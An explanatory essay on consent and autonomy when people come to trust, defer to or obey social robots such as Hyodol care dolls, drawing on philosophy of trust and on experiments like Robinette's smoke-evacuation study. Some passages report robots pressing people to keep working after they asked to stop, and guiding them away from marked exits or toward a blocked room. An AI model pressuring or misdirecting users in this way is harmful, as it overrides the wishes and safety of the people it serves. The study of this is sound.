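# Consent and Autonomy When People Come to Trust or Defer to Social Robots

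## What are trust, deference and consent when the other party is a robot?

A social robot is a physical machine designed to interact with people through human or animal social cues, such as speech, gaze, gesture or displayed emotion. Some look like people, some look like dogs or seals, and a few consist mainly of a screen on a pole. They remind people to take medicine, lead them down hospital corridors and keep them company. Philosophers, psychologists and roboticists study how people come to trust these robots and act on their prompts, and whether those people have meaningfully agreed to it.

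*In ageing South Korea, AI dolls care for the elderly* (Geo News, June 2026) describes Bang Chun-ja, a 78-year-old former hairdresser who lives alone in Yongin, south of Seoul, and spends her days with a Hyodol, a soft talking doll with pigtails. The doll greets her when she comes in, plays songs when she is bored, reminds her about meals and medicine, and has lines telling her it loves her. Bang has limited contact with her daughter and became severely depressed after back surgery. She told the reporters that she prefers the doll to people and that "when I'm with Hyodol, I never get hurt."

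Bang's municipality provided the doll. Hyodol users agree in advance that certain recordings, about sleep, mood, meals and pain, may go to their welfare workers. This fits the usual legal and medical idea of consent, a decision someone makes at a particular moment after hearing what is at stake. It is much harder to identify when a user agrees to let the doll's voice matter to her. That kind of trust may grow over months of greetings and reminders, and she may not notice it until it has formed.

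### What makes a robot social

Nyholm et al. (2023), in *Social Robots and Society*, describe a robot as an embodied machine that uses sensors to take in information about its surroundings and actuators to respond, in order to perform a set task. A social robot is one designed to interact with people in interpersonal ways. Sweeney (2022), in *Trusting social robots*, uses a broader definition that includes the Roomba vacuum cleaner, because some households name it and talk to it, although nobody designed it for that. The narrower definition suits questions of consent better because it picks out machines whose social effect was intended. The Roomba still shows how little it takes to trigger anthropomorphism, the attribution of human traits, feelings or intentions to something that is not human. Nyholm et al. note that some critics regard this tendency as simply a mistake, while many social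 roboticists treat it as a tool.

A chatbot on a phone falls outside the definition because it has no body. The distinction is not sharp, though, because a social robot can contain a chatbot. Hyodol, for example, uses ChatGPT for unscripted conversation and mixes this with scripts that the company wrote.

Robot pets are the oldest kind of social robot on the consumer market. Sony first sold its Aibo dog in 1999 and revived it in 2018. In June 2026, the company said it would stop selling Aibo in Japan once stocks ran out, but would continue repairs and keep marketing it in the United States, according to The Straits Times' *Sony to end sales of robot pet dog Aibo in Japan* (2026). Casio's furry Moflin has kept children company in a Tokyo hospital since February, according to The Straits Times' *Japan's entertainment robots diversify with AI, offer comfort* (2026). Robohub's *Research could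 guide the future design of social robots* (2026) features the Qoobo, a cushion with a swinging tail. Talking companions include Hyodol, the lamp-like ElliQ in the United States and Sharp's palm-sized Poketomo, modelled on a meerkat. Other robots move about and do errands. Digital Journal's *'Alter-Ego'* (2026) described a 1.2-metre-tall robot in an Italian hospital that can bring a patient a bottle of water, guide them to treatment, or stand in for a doctor working remotely. Humanoids such as NAO and Pepper have a stylised human shape, and a few androids copy the human body closely.

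Counts of these robots are patchy. Hyodol's maker says that about 14,500 of its dolls are in use in South Korea, some privately owned, some rented from governments and some in nursing homes. The Korean journalist 구 (2026), in *7살 손주 ‘효돌이’로 돌봄 주고받는 쌍방향 소통*, found the doll in 185 local governments but gave a total of only about 500, which is hard to reconcile with the maker's figure unless the two count different things. The International Federation of Robotics, in *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026), put worldwide sales of consumer robots at almost 34.2 million in 2025, based on a sample of 238 suppliers. That total includes social interaction robots but does not list them separately from household machines, which make up most of it. Suppliers sold only about 7,000 full-size humanoids in 2025, for commercial and professional work.

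### Reliance, trust, compliance, deference and obedience

People use these five words interchangeably in everyday speech and in a good deal of research. The story of Bang and her doll can show how they differ, though much of it from here on is invented for that purpose.

Suppose she stops setting an alarm for her tablets because the doll's reminder always comes on time. This is **reliance**. She acts on the expectation that the doll will work as it should, and expects nothing of it morally. If the battery dies and she misses a dose, she will be annoyed, much as she would be with a stopped clock. Sweeney uses the philosophers' stock example of a ladder, which we rely on to hold us, though it would be odd to say we trust it.

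**Trust** means accepting vulnerability to another party because one expects it to act well. Sweeney, citing the philosopher Richard Holton, writes that trust is usually distinguished from reliance by a readiness to feel betrayed. Suppose Bang tells the doll things she keeps from her daughter, and later learns that a welfare worker has heard a recording. If she feels betrayed by the doll itself, as she might by a friend, she had trusted it.

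Philosophers disagree about whether a robot can be a proper object of trust. Many accounts of trust set conditions on the trusted party. Russell Hardin's requires it to count my interests among its own, which no doll does. Mark Coeckelbergh argued in 2012 that appearances are enough, because people trust robots that seem to play the social game well. Jonathan Tallant replies with the case of Wiley, a five-year-old whose sister tricks him into believing that his blackboard is talking to him. Wiley really does trust the blackboard, but he shouldn't, because nobody is there. Sweeney takes a middle position. On her account, a social robot is a product with a fictional character laid over it, and users can switch between the two views. They may trust the character if they also judge independently whether the product is reliable.

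It is fairly clear that people at least talk as if they trust robots. Sweeney quotes from a long-term study in which de Graaf and colleagues placed a rabbit-shaped robot with adults over fifty. One participant said, "I only trusted it when it believed me."

**Compliance** is narrower and means doing what one is asked on a particular occasion while free to refuse. Hyodol makes unprompted requests for a pat on the head or a hand to hold, and a user who obliges has complied, even if she doesn't trust the doll or rely on it for anything.

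**Deference** means letting another's judgement replace one's own on some matter. For example, Bang may think she has already taken her morning tablet when the doll announces that it is time to take it. If she accepts the announcement over her own memory, she defers. If the announcement is wrong, she could take a double dose.

**Obedience** goes further still. It means following instructions because they come from a certain party, rather than because of their content, so that part of one's decision-making passes to that party. If Bang goes to bed at nine because the doll told her to, and would have ignored the same suggestion from a neighbour, she is obeying. Matthew Gladden had this condition in mind when he proposed in 2014 that people might submit to a charismatic robot without ever having chosen to.

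The five are not stages that each depend on the one before. People obey officials they distrust, and they defer to a stranger's directions without any bond.

### What an experiment can see

ABC News' *A robot is helping an ailing couple stay in their home* (2026) gives a good example of compliance. Brian Marquis, 59, has dementia and a brain injury from a car crash. Several times a day, a wheeled robot that he and his wife Brenda call Robbie rolls into their living room in New Hampshire. It asks, "Do you want to exercise now? Please answer yes or no." Marquis says yes, stands up and follows the workout video on its screen.

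His yes would sound the same whether he trusts the robot, enjoys the exercise, has fallen into the habit, or wants to please his wife, who started the search for a robot.

Most experiments with robots measure little beyond compliance, because it is easy to observe. Researchers can count how often participants do what the robot asks and compare versions of the robot within a single short session. Deference and obedience depend on why a person acted, so detecting them takes a more elaborate experiment. To test for deference, a researcher has to give participants grounds to form their own judgement and then have the robot contradict it. To test for obedience, the researcher has to keep the instruction the same and change its source. A test of trust has to give participants something they could lose. Without these controls, a high rate of compliance could reflect politeness, curiosity or a wish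 to help the experimenter. Non-compliance doesn't show a lack of trust either, since a woman who trusts her doll completely may still skip lunch because she isn't hungry.

Researchers also measure trust with questionnaires. Cameron, Collins and colleagues (2023) explain in *The Social Triad Model* that older scales come from studies of automation and mostly treat trust as a belief in reliability. Newer scales add items about sincerity or ethics, and some participants answer these with "does not apply", especially when the robot has no human shape or synthetic voice. Some of these participants explain that the robot has no agency, or that it serves someone outside the encounter.

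### The third party

Cameron and colleagues take that second explanation seriously. They add a third party, the deployer, to the user and robot that studies of human–robot interaction usually describe. The deployer is whoever the user regards as responsible for the robot, such as a researcher, an employer or a company. The deployer need not have programmed anything, but decides why the robot is there, what users hear about it beforehand and where the interaction ends. Their model draws on Clark and Fischer, who compare social robots with puppets and ventriloquists' dummies. In each case, people see a character, know they are the audience, and assume that an authority, often out of sight, is responsible for it.

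Some evidence on blame is consistent with this. In studies that Cameron and colleagues cite, people blamed a robot more than a human for the same error. When they could also blame the person in charge, they shifted blame from the robot to its owner, but not from a human worker to the manager.

Participants' trust in the deployer can affect laboratory results too. Cameron and colleagues compared three studies in which people guided a robot arm to pull bolts out of narrow tubes, one with university staff and students and two with factory workers. The university volunteers had little reason to distrust the people running the study, because they knew the institution and its consent procedures, and nothing in the task could count against them at work. Cooperation with the robot may then depend a good deal on trust in the university, whereas an employee who suspects the motives behind a new machine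 may also distrust the machine. Cameron and colleagues therefore ask "social towards whom?" of research on social trust.

In a home, the third party is often two or three organizations with different purposes. Hello Robot makes the machine in the Marquises' flat, and a University of New Hampshire laboratory runs it with federal research money. Korean local governments hand out care dolls, and 124 governments use a plush one called Chorongi, according to *‘말벗 AI’에 의존하는 노인들… “챗봇 넘어 진짜 돌봄 로봇 필요”* (구, 2026). The governments want to reach people who live alone, and some of the devices they supply can detect signs of a "lonely death". The country recorded more than 3,920 such deaths in 2024. Hyodol's maker has its own aims, and uses voice recordings internally to train the doll's chatbot.

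The company also chose the doll's character. Its head, Kim Ji-hee, told AFP, in a report carried by Geo News, that she made the doll dependent on its owner because many older Koreans have spent their lives providing for others and feel empty once nobody needs them. In one of her earliest scripts, the doll greets a user at the door with the words, "Grandma, where have you been? I waited for you all day." Kim wrote that affection into the doll for a purpose, quite possibly a kind one. Cameron and colleagues observe that a robot's simulated benevolence may reflect or mask the intentions behind its deployment, and that current methods of measuring trust are poorly suited to distinguishing the two.

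### Autonomy and informed consent

Engineers call a robot autonomous when it runs without a human operator. In ethics, autonomy is a person's capacity to govern their own life by their own values and reasons, though philosophers disagree about what makes a value one's own. Taking advice, such as a doctor's, is not in itself a loss of autonomy.

Informed consent is one of the main ways medicine and research protect that capacity. It is permission that a competent person gives voluntarily after being told, and understanding, what matters to the decision. Writers on medical ethics commonly divide it into five elements, and each has a fairly definite meaning for a robot in the home.

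*Disclosure* means telling the user what matters. For a care doll, this would plausibly include who receives the recordings, and perhaps also that a company wrote the affectionate things it says, and why.

*Understanding* is a separate requirement, because a person can be told all this and not understand it. A user might know that her doll is a machine and still think it misses her.

*Voluntariness* requires that nobody forces or manipulates the choice. The town hall does not coerce a lonely person with little other company by making her an offer, but someone has to check that she feels able to refuse.

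*Competence* is the ability to make the decision in question. It varies with the decision, so a man with dementia may be able to say whether he wants to exercise but unable to weigh up a research programme.

*Authorisation* is the act of giving permission, and it covers only what the person permits. When Marquis says yes to Robbie, he authorises one workout. A Hyodol user who agrees to share her health recordings has not yet authorised the doll to influence when she eats or sleeps.

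## Can people come to obey a robot without ever deciding to?

Informed consent assumes that a person at some point considers a proposal and accepts or refuses it. Mark Coeckelbergh, a philosopher of technology, argued in 2012 that trust in machines often forms without any such moment. Gladden extended the idea to obedience in *The Social Robot as ‘Charismatic Leader’* in 2014, predicting that people will one day discover that they already obey robots without having decided to.

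### Trust by choice and trust by relation

Coeckelbergh wants to correct a view of trust that he calls "contractarian-individualist." It starts with separate individuals who have their own aims and create social relations by choosing and agreeing. A person estimates whether another party will do something, weighs what she could gain or lose, and then decides whether to trust. Diego Gambetta, for example, defined trust as the subjective probability that one agent assigns to another's performing some action. Mariarosaria Taddeo, who writes about trust in digital systems, starts from a rational agent choosing the best way to reach a goal. Coeckelbergh even includes John Weckert in this group. Weckert thinks people tend to treat others as trustworthy first and evaluate them afterwards, but he still describes trust as a stance that an individual takes up and may revise.

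On this view, trust creates obligations much as a promise does. Someone who agrees to watch a stranger's bag owes the stranger an explanation if he wanders off. But he owes nothing to a neighbour who secretly relies on his morning radio to wake up, because he doesn't know the neighbour is relying on it.

Coeckelbergh prefers what he calls a phenomenological-social approach. Phenomenology is the branch of philosophy that starts from how people experience the world. In this approach, the community comes before the individual. People already depend on one another in their families, workplaces and towns, and trust is part of those relations from the start. They can assess somebody, but they do it from inside relations they didn't build and only partly control.

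Coeckelbergh thinks people can have social relations with robots. They may treat a robot as a tool and ask only whether it works, or they may meet it as a "quasi-other", something that appears to them as a person or an animal although they know it is neither. He adds that, however the robot appears, if a person's dealings with it grow into a social relation, that relation already includes trust. The person feels this trust rather than stating it, and it doesn't depend on what they would say about the robot if asked.

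The two approaches would describe the arrival of a care doll differently. An individualist would look for the point when the user judged the doll reliable enough to listen to. Coeckelbergh would notice that a welfare worker the user already knew had brought the doll, and that it had been greeting her at the door for weeks before she formed any opinion of it.

An individualist has a good reply, which is to change the principle from "people trust only when they have a good reason to" to "people trust unless they have a good reason not to". Both sides can then agree that trust is usually the default, and that nobody thinks about it until something goes wrong.

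Coeckelbergh answers that calling trust a "default" reintroduces the individualist picture. In computing, a default is a preselected option that the user can change, so the word implies that a person can always see her trust as a setting and change it. He thinks people are often unable to do this. They get drawn into trusting someone despite good reasons not to, and they sometimes mistrust people who have given them every reason for confidence. He adds that anyone who is aware that she could switch off her trust has already begun to mistrust.

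This seems right about how trust feels, but it shows less about what people can do. Most people never open most of the settings on their phones, though they could still change them. Coeckelbergh offers no evidence on whether a person who doesn't experience her trust as optional could withdraw it if she tried. He accepts that people sometimes assess whom to trust. He also leaves some hypotheses for others to test, including that people will trust robots more in cultures where robots are already part of ordinary life.

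### Gladden's argument

Gladden's argument that people will come to obey robots without deciding to has five steps.

1. A leader can have power over people because they like or admire the leader, or want the leader's approval.
2. People readily form social relations with machines, so a robot could have this kind of power as well. It could get it through moral example, superhuman knowledge or romantic allure.
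3. People want such leaders and are already working towards them, in fiction and in engineering.
4. Obedience to a technology grows out of countless small acts, and a person may perform all of them without once deciding to obey.
5. People will therefore never decide to follow charismatic robots. They will find out afterwards that they already do.

Gladden starts from French and Raven's well-known classification of social power, which listed five bases and to which Raven later added a sixth. Coercive power is the ability to punish, and reward power is the ability to give people things they want. Legitimate power comes with an office. Expert power depends on skills that people believe the leader has, and informational power depends on control over what they get to know. Referent power rests on followers' feelings towards the leader, such as fondness, kinship, shared values or a longing for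 approval. Gladden is mainly concerned with referent power, which he finds harder to imagine in a robot than the other five. He can fairly easily imagine a robot with legitimate power, for instance, if a government appoints it to an official post.

He treats the sociologist Max Weber's concept of charismatic authority as one form of referent power. Followers obey out of "devotion to the exceptional sanctity, heroism or exemplary character" of their leader. A robot could hold such authority if people saw it as holy or heroic, even if it was neither.

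Gladden then sorts possible robot leaders into three types. One, the "Saint-Martyr," wins followers by its moral superiority, which storytellers usually show through self-sacrifice. His main example is the Tachikomas, the thinking tanks in the Japanese series *Ghost in the Shell: Stand Alone Complex*, which die rescuing a human colleague. He expects some people to prefer such a leader to human ones, given the human record of nepotism, corruption and war.

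The "Superintelligence" attracts people by its knowledge. Unlike with expert power, followers would be drawn to this knowledge even if it were of no use to them. The starship Minds in Iain Banks's Culture novels are examples. Arthur Kuflik had already asked in 1999 whether people would come to serve robots wiser and kinder than themselves, as believers serve a loving god. The "Seducer" leads by romantic or sexual appeal, like the false Maria in Fritz Lang's *Metropolis*, a robot that incites the city's workers to a destructive revolt.

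Gladden supports the claim about small acts with the example of email. In 1983, only 23 per cent of American computer owners expected to find it very useful. By the time he wrote, a typical manager spent up to a quarter of the working day answering it, and few could remember deciding to check it at weekends or to type a reply to one person while talking to another. His subtler example is the smartphone. A buyer may spend days comparing two brands without ever asking whether she wants a phone to supervise her.

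### Where the argument falls short

Trust does not entail obedience, and Gladden himself notes that the two can occur separately. A patient may trust her pharmacist completely and still decide for herself whether to take the pills. Coeckelbergh's claim is about trust, so even if people do come to trust robots without deciding to, something more has to happen before they let robots decide for them. Referent power is supposed to bring this about, but nothing in Coeckelbergh's account shows that it will.

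Gladden makes the gap look smaller than it is by using "obedience" very broadly. He counts buying a product because a favourite celebrity endorses it, and even changing one's view of a policy after hearing an admired politician's arguments. The shopper may be deferring to the celebrity's taste, but the voter may simply have heard a good argument. If obedience covers all this, people surely will obey robots, but that conclusion is much less worrying. Gladden gives no example of someone obeying a robot in the narrower sense of following an instruction because of who gave it.

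His closest example is the recorded voice that tells passengers to stand clear of the train doors. He concedes that people obey the voice because it "represents and extends the power" of the people who put it there, so passengers are obeying the railway. In 2014 he thought robots with social power of their own were only starting to appear. A care doll today raises the same difficulty, since a user who does what it asks may be deferring to the town hall that supplied it.

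Fiction makes up much of the remaining evidence. Gladden regards it as a kind of research and development, in which a society tries out machines it cannot yet build. Engineers may get some of their ideas this way. A novel can also show what readers find believable or tempting, which is weak evidence about what they would do.

The stories don't fit his conclusion very well. In Villiers de l'Isle-Adam's 1886 novel, an English lord leaves his fiancée for the android Hadaly, knowing that it is a machine. In one of Harry Harrison's comic novels, a planet decides to adopt the economic philosophy of a charismatic robot. In both stories, people choose to follow the robot. The workers in *Metropolis* are tricked about who is speaking to them, because the robot has the face of a woman they already revere, but a person can still deliberately decide to follow an impostor.

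Real social robots look little like his three types. Nobody has taken Hyodol for a saint or a superintelligence. Its maker wrote it as a needy grandchild, so users may do what it asks because they feel it depends on them. That could still be referent power, since fondness is one of its sources, but it is very different from the devotion to an exceptional leader that Weber described. People would also be more likely to notice that kind of devotion in themselves than a gradual habit of doing what a small doll asks.

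The comparison with email is better. Many people slid into habits that they would have rejected if offered them all at once on the first day, and a household could slide into life with a robot in the same way. The smartphone example is also relevant to consent, because choosing between products doesn't show that a person has considered whether to have one. But email is a channel between people, and a manager who answers it on Sunday is responding to her boss or her clients, so her habit shows dependence on a technology and perhaps obedience to people. People can also reverse such habits by turning off notifications, and France and some other countries have given employees a right to ignore work messages outside working hours.

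The most serious weakness in the argument is its move from "may" to "will". Gladden first writes that a person *may* at no point make a conscious decision to submit to a piece of technology, but a few lines later he states that neither individuals nor society *will* have the opportunity to make one. The second claim doesn't follow from the first, because people can reconsider a relationship they never consciously chose. Few people can name the day they decided to be somebody's friend, yet people often end friendships after thinking about them. Similarly, a person who discovers that she has been obeying a robot then has a chance to stop. Gladden does say that the relation might by then be "fervent and unshakeable", but he gives no reason to expect this.

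Coeckelbergh doesn't go nearly that far. He lists the truster's freedom among the preconditions of trust, because nobody can force another person to trust. In his social approach, individuals have less control over whether they trust, but they still have some, and he states outright that people can assess their relations rationally. His closing practical advice would also be pointless if nobody could act on it. He says that designers should adjust the appearance of robots so that people form accurate expectations of them, and that a machine may sometimes need to explain what it can and cannot do.

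Legislatures have begun to decide for society as a whole. The European Union's AI Act of 2024, for example, has rules on manipulative systems and on telling people that they are dealing with a machine. Gladden could answer that a law on what companies may sell doesn't give people a choice about whether to be led by what those companies do sell. This objection has some merit, since Korean municipalities decided to order care dolls, but the people who now live with the dolls may never have faced a similar decision. Still, he claimed that no one would have such an opportunity, and that has turned out to be wrong.

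A more modest claim survives. A person can come to defer to a robot, and conceivably to obey it, through many small acts, without making any single decision that someone could identify as her consent. Whether this is unique to robots depends on an older dispute about trust between people.

### Can anyone decide to trust?

Baier's *Trust and Antitrust* (1986) starts from the fact that people cannot always guard what they care about. She couldn't constantly watch over her stamp collection or take her rubber tree with her when she traveled, so she had to leave them in someone's care. But needing to trust someone doesn't produce trust. In a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Trust* discusses at length, she called "Trust me!" an invitation that most people cannot accept at will. Either they already trust the speaker, or they want to know why they should.

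Some readers took Baier to mean that trust begins with an act of acceptance, because she had defined it as accepted vulnerability to another's possible ill will. Baier (1997), in *Response to Olli Lagerspetz*, denied this. Accepting vulnerability is nothing like accepting an offer of marriage, she wrote, and the thought of betrayal need never cross the truster's mind. In *Trust*, her lectures on the subject, she observed that trust has a special "feel", which people notice most when it is missing, for instance after moving from a safe neighbourhood to a tense one. *Baier's Hume*, a chapter on her work, argues that if people start out trusting one another without having chosen to, philosophers don't have to explain why trust begins, only why people stop trusting or why they trust one person and not another.

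Baier would not have said that people can trust a doll, since she thought they could rely on objects but not trust them. For anyone who disagrees, her account suggests that researchers who study the first meeting between a person and a robot could learn as much from the day the person gives up on it. It also offers a test for trust that nobody chose to give, which is whether the trust would survive if the truster knew what the other party was relying on to keep it going. A user who learned that a company had scripted her doll's neediness might not mind, or she might put the doll away. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, people often can't apply this test to themselves without ceasing to trust, so someone else may have to apply it for them.

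Richard Holton thinks that people can decide to trust. In his example, a drama student stands in a circle of classmates, closes her eyes and lets herself fall. She may be unsure that the others will catch her, and decide to trust them anyway. For Holton, trust is reliance from what he calls the participant stance, the attitude people take towards those they hold responsible and may resent or thank. A frail man could decide to trust a robot in this way before it lifts him out of bed. But he would first have to regard the robot as someone rather than a thing, and Holton's example doesn't show that he could decide to do that. On Sweeney's account, mentioned earlier, he could do it in the way people go along with a fictional character.

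Hieronymi (2008), in *The Reasons of Trust*, objects that the uncertain student hasn't fully trusted anybody. She has *entrusted* herself to the group, which is an action, and people can act for all sorts of reasons, such as wanting the class to get along. Full trust includes the belief that the others will catch her, and nobody can believe something merely because it would be useful to. Hieronymi imagines two people who agree to meet for dinner. During the day, one of them hears that the other's friends are celebrating elsewhere. She doubts that he will come but goes to the restaurant anyway. When he arrives and hears about this, he may well be more bothered by her doubt than touched by her decision to go. *Trust, Reliance and the Participant Stance* presents a related view, that people can rely on someone for practical reasons but cannot trust someone for such reasons.

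If this is correct, a consent form for a care robot can at most obtain a person's agreement to entrust her care to the robot, not her trust in it. If a social worker tells a widow that the robot will let her stay in her own home, she has an excellent reason to accept it, but no reason to believe what it tells her. Whether she later comes to trust it will depend on what she sees it do. Fortunately, beliefs respond to evidence, so a person who never chose to trust a robot may stop trusting it once she learns that it is unreliable.

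Karen Jones's work on trust makes that less certain. In 1996 she described trust as optimism about another's goodwill and competence, together with an expectation that the other will be moved by the thought that one is counting on them. She has since dropped the part about goodwill, but still holds that trust works like an emotion. Emotions draw attention to whatever justifies them, so a daughter who trusts her mother notices reasons to trust her, just as she would notice reasons for anger if she were angry. Jones calls this affective looping, because the feeling supplies reasons for it to continue. A man who is fond of his robot might remember the forty reminders that came on time and explain away the two that didn't. Warnings would then be less effective than Hieronymi's account suggests, especially if they come after he has grown fond of the robot.

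The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that, on either theory, people can cultivate trust indirectly by putting themselves where they will see evidence of trustworthiness. A designer can also arrange that evidence, so a user may come to trust a robot through the designer's choice rather than her own.

### Trust as not asking

All these writers assume that trust involves some view of the other party's mind, but Nguyen's *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude* describes a form of trust that doesn't. To trust something in his sense is to be disposed to take for granted that it will do its job and to brush off questions about whether it will. People can trust a climbing rope or the ground in this way. This kind of trust includes much of what other philosophers would call reliance, so it applies to robots even if nobody can trust them in the stricter sense.

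People can have this attitude without noticing it. Nguyen didn't realize how much he had been trusting other drivers until one lost control on a narrow country road and hit him head-on. Afterwards he thought no worse of the average driver's goodwill and depended on other drivers just as much, but he could no longer stop worrying about them.

People can come to trust something by deciding to work toward it, or without any decision. Novice climbers often know that their ropes are safe and still can't stop thinking about them. One training method has them fall a short distance, over and over, until falling bores them. They decide to begin the training, but they don't control when they start to trust the ropes. A toddler who eats whatever his father hands him has never considered whether to trust him. Both kinds of trust can be revised, but only for fairly strong reasons. This resistance to doubt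 makes trust useful, because nobody has time to keep checking everything.

Of these accounts, Nguyen's comes closest to giving Gladden the support he needs. Nguyen treats his phone's calendar alerts as immediate directives about where to go next. He and his wife keep a shopping list in a shared online document, and whoever is in the shop buys what is on it without asking who added what. In his terms, they have let the list into their agency. This also gives the company that stores the document the power to add or delete items. A care robot's reminders could acquire the same standing in a household, and an overnight software update could then change when an old woman eats without anyone in the house knowing. Nguyen regards people who connect new devices too eagerly as gullible in a new way, because they let something into their decisions without considering what else comes with it.

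The calendar shows him appointments he entered himself, and the list holds what he and his wife decided to buy, but a robot that recommends an earlier bedtime is passing on somebody else's decision.

Jeff Buechner and Herman Tavani explain unchosen trust through places and institutions. In 2011 they applied the philosopher Margaret Urban Walker's "diffuse, default" model of trust to artificial agents. Trust of this sort is a background expectation that things will go as they should, and it needn't be directed at any particular person. *Trusting the (ro)botic other* (2016) describes how it might work with robots that people meet inside an institution, such as a hospital. If people trust the hospital, they assume its staff have already tested the robot, and they treat it as trustworthy from the start. Strictly speaking, they are relying on the hospital to answer for the robot.

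That agrees with the finding by Cameron and colleagues that cooperation with a robot may depend on trust in whoever deployed it. Patients in such a place have not chosen to trust the robot, but most of them could say why they do, and they know where to complain. The model works less well in a private home, where the robot is not part of an institution and its owner may not know which company runs it. Under this model, the right default also depends on circumstances. Walker and others hold that how trusting people should be at first depends on the social climate, so a patient whom a hospital has treated badly has good reason to be warier from the start.

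Safdari (2024), in *Toward an empathy-based trust in human-otheroid relations*, argues that a person's trust in a robot begins with empathy. The person responds to the robot as though it had a mind, and trust then grows out of a long shared history. Most researchers, according to Safdari, think instead that people build up trust by judging how reliable robots are. If Safdari is right, the important part of the process happens over months and starts with a reaction that nobody decides to have. Safdari also responds to critics who say that trusting a machine makes no sense, or that it does harm and people ought to prevent it.

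Almost everyone in this dispute accepts that trust can begin without a decision. Even Holton claims only that people can sometimes decide to trust. Trust between people therefore normally begins without a decision, so the lack of one can't by itself be the problem with trusting a robot.

### Unchosen, unnoticed, irreversible

Gladden's prediction that people will "discover" their obedience combines three claims that researchers could test separately. Deference is *unchosen* if the person never decided to let the robot influence her on the matter. It is *unnoticed* if she doesn't know the robot influences her, or badly underestimates how much. It is *irreversible* if she cannot stop deferring when she has a good reason to stop and wants to.

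A person can come to rely on a robot without deciding to, without noticing, or without being able to stop, and any of these can be true without the others. A widower may drift into eating lunch when his robot suggests it, but know that he does and be able to stop. A woman recovering from a stroke may choose to follow a robot's exercise plan and not notice, a year later, that she now asks it about everything else. Someone else may see how much he depends on a robot's company and find that he can't give it up.

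Unchosen, unnoticed and irreversible deference also matter differently for consent. If deference is only unchosen, somebody can ask the person later whether she is content with it, and her answer can largely substitute for a decision at the start. If she also hasn't noticed it, she has no reason to raise the subject, so other people have to. If it is irreversible, asking her comes too late, because she can't stop deferring even if she objects.

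An interview at the end of a study is not enough to establish whether people chose to defer to a robot, because people forget small decisions and sometimes remember clear-cut ones they never made. Researchers would do better to ask participants every week from the day the robot arrives. If a participant says in the first week that she has decided to follow all the robot's instructions about her medication, she has chosen to defer, even if she doesn't remember the decision months later.

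Researchers could test whether people notice that they are deferring to a robot by varying its behaviour at random and comparing the effect with what people report. The robot might suggest going to bed at 9:30 on some nights and 10:30 on others. If a resident turns her lights out earlier on the 9:30 nights but sincerely says that the robot doesn't affect her bedtime, she is deferring without knowing it. Researchers can detect something similar on a small scale in a single laboratory session. They can also test whether people follow a robot when they have reason not to, but they cannot observe a habit forming in one session.

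Irreversibility is the hardest of the three to establish, and strict irreversibility is probably rare. It makes more sense to measure how hard it is to get someone to stop deferring to the robot. After several months, researchers could tell half the participants that the robot's advice about sleep is out of date, and see how many of them still follow it a few weeks later. They could also offer to take the robot away, and record who refuses, who agrees and then asks for it back, and who hardly misses it.

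## Do people follow robots when they have reason not to?

Between 2013 and 2018, several groups of roboticists gave people a reason to ignore a robot and recorded how they responded. Some of the robots had just made a mistake. Others asked for something odd or against the rules, and one kept pressing people to work after they had said they wanted to stop. These robots followed short scripts or had a hidden operator, and robots today can hold much better conversations. But writers who say that people obey robots still rely largely on these experiments.

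### Following a robot through smoke

Paul Robinette and colleagues at the Georgia Institute of Technology ran the best-known experiment, reported in *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (2016). A robot labeled "Emergency Guide Robot" led each volunteer to a conference room to fill in a survey and read a magazine article. For half of the volunteers, it first went into the wrong room and drove in circles. While the volunteer read behind a closed door, the researchers filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off the fire alarm. The volunteer opened the door and saw the robot in the smoke, now lit with red LEDs and pointing to an exit at the back of the building. The doorway the volunteer had come in by, which was marked with exit signs, was in another direction.

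All 26 volunteers followed the robot, including those who had watched it get lost a few minutes earlier. Robinette had expected those who saw it get lost to stop following it.

According to the Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016), 42 people took part, which leaves 16 for some smaller variations. In one, the robot stopped on the way to the conference room and an experimenter told the volunteer that it had broken down. These people followed it in the smoke too. In another, the robot pointed to a dark room with furniture blocking the way in. Some volunteers still followed its directions, and most did not leave the way they had come in, though that majority would also include anyone who stood still and waited.

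The main result is less surprising than it sounds. A back exit is a plausible way out of a burning building, and a robot that can't find a meeting room may still be able to lead people to a fire exit. The volunteers had also come to the building to follow this robot, at the experimenters' request. Several said afterwards that its illuminated sign had made it seem legitimate. The experiment didn't compare the robot with a human guide or a lit arrow, so we can't tell whether people would have followed those just as readily. The dark room is a much better test of overtrust (trusting a system more than its abilities warrant), but only a handful of people faced it.

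Screen-based experiments had different results. *Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations* (Robinette, Howard and Wagner, 2017) describes an experiment in which people went through a virtual maze in two rounds, choosing in each whether to use a robot guide. The guide performed poorly in two of the three conditions. According to the Georgia Tech Research Institute, people in simulations without a realistic emergency did not trust a robot that had already made mistakes. The researchers suspect that the robot in the smoke became an authority figure because people were short of time. If so, a person who would sensibly stop using a bad guide in ordinary conditions might still follow it during an alarm.

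A later study with real smoke alarms supports the basic finding that people follow guide robots in a fire. *Characterizing evacuee behavior during a robot guided evacuation* (2023) reports on 112 people who thought they had come for a different experiment. When the alarm sounded, a robot offered to lead them to a distant and less familiar exit, and about 95 per cent went with it. The study varied the robot's design and whether people were alone or in a group, so it adds little on whether people follow a robot despite good evidence against it.

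### Swift trust, or nowhere else to go

Organisational researchers use the term *swift trust* for trust that forms between people who have just met, for example in a temporary team, and that rests on cues such as someone's role or reputation. Someone who encounters an unfamiliar robot in a smoky corridor might trust it in this way because of its sign, but she might also follow it without trusting it.

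Weerawardhana, Akintunde and colleagues (2024), in *More Than Trust*, tried to separate trust from compliance by asking people why they would comply. They point out that Robinette's team may have suggested trust to participants by asking whether their decision to use the robot meant that they trusted it. Their own participants considered three requests from an unfamiliar robot: to follow it to an assembly point during a fire alarm, to hand over identification, and to unplug the internet cable of another robot that it said had malfunctioned. In one study, 46 people watched videos of a semi-humanoid robot and a small box on wheels. In another, 50 people answered online, first without knowing who had deployed the robot and then assuming that a specialist had, such as a fire marshal or a security guard.

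| Request | Semi-humanoid, on video | Small wheeled robot, on video | Online, deployer unknown | Online, specialist deployer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow it in a fire | 93% | 79% | 94% | 96% |
| Hand over ID | 25% | 38% | 26% | 38% |
| Unplug the cable | 66% | 88% | 32% | 44% |

The figures are the shares of people who said they would comply. Nobody met a robot, and the cable row suggests that such predictions are unstable, since far more people agreed after watching a video than in the online survey.

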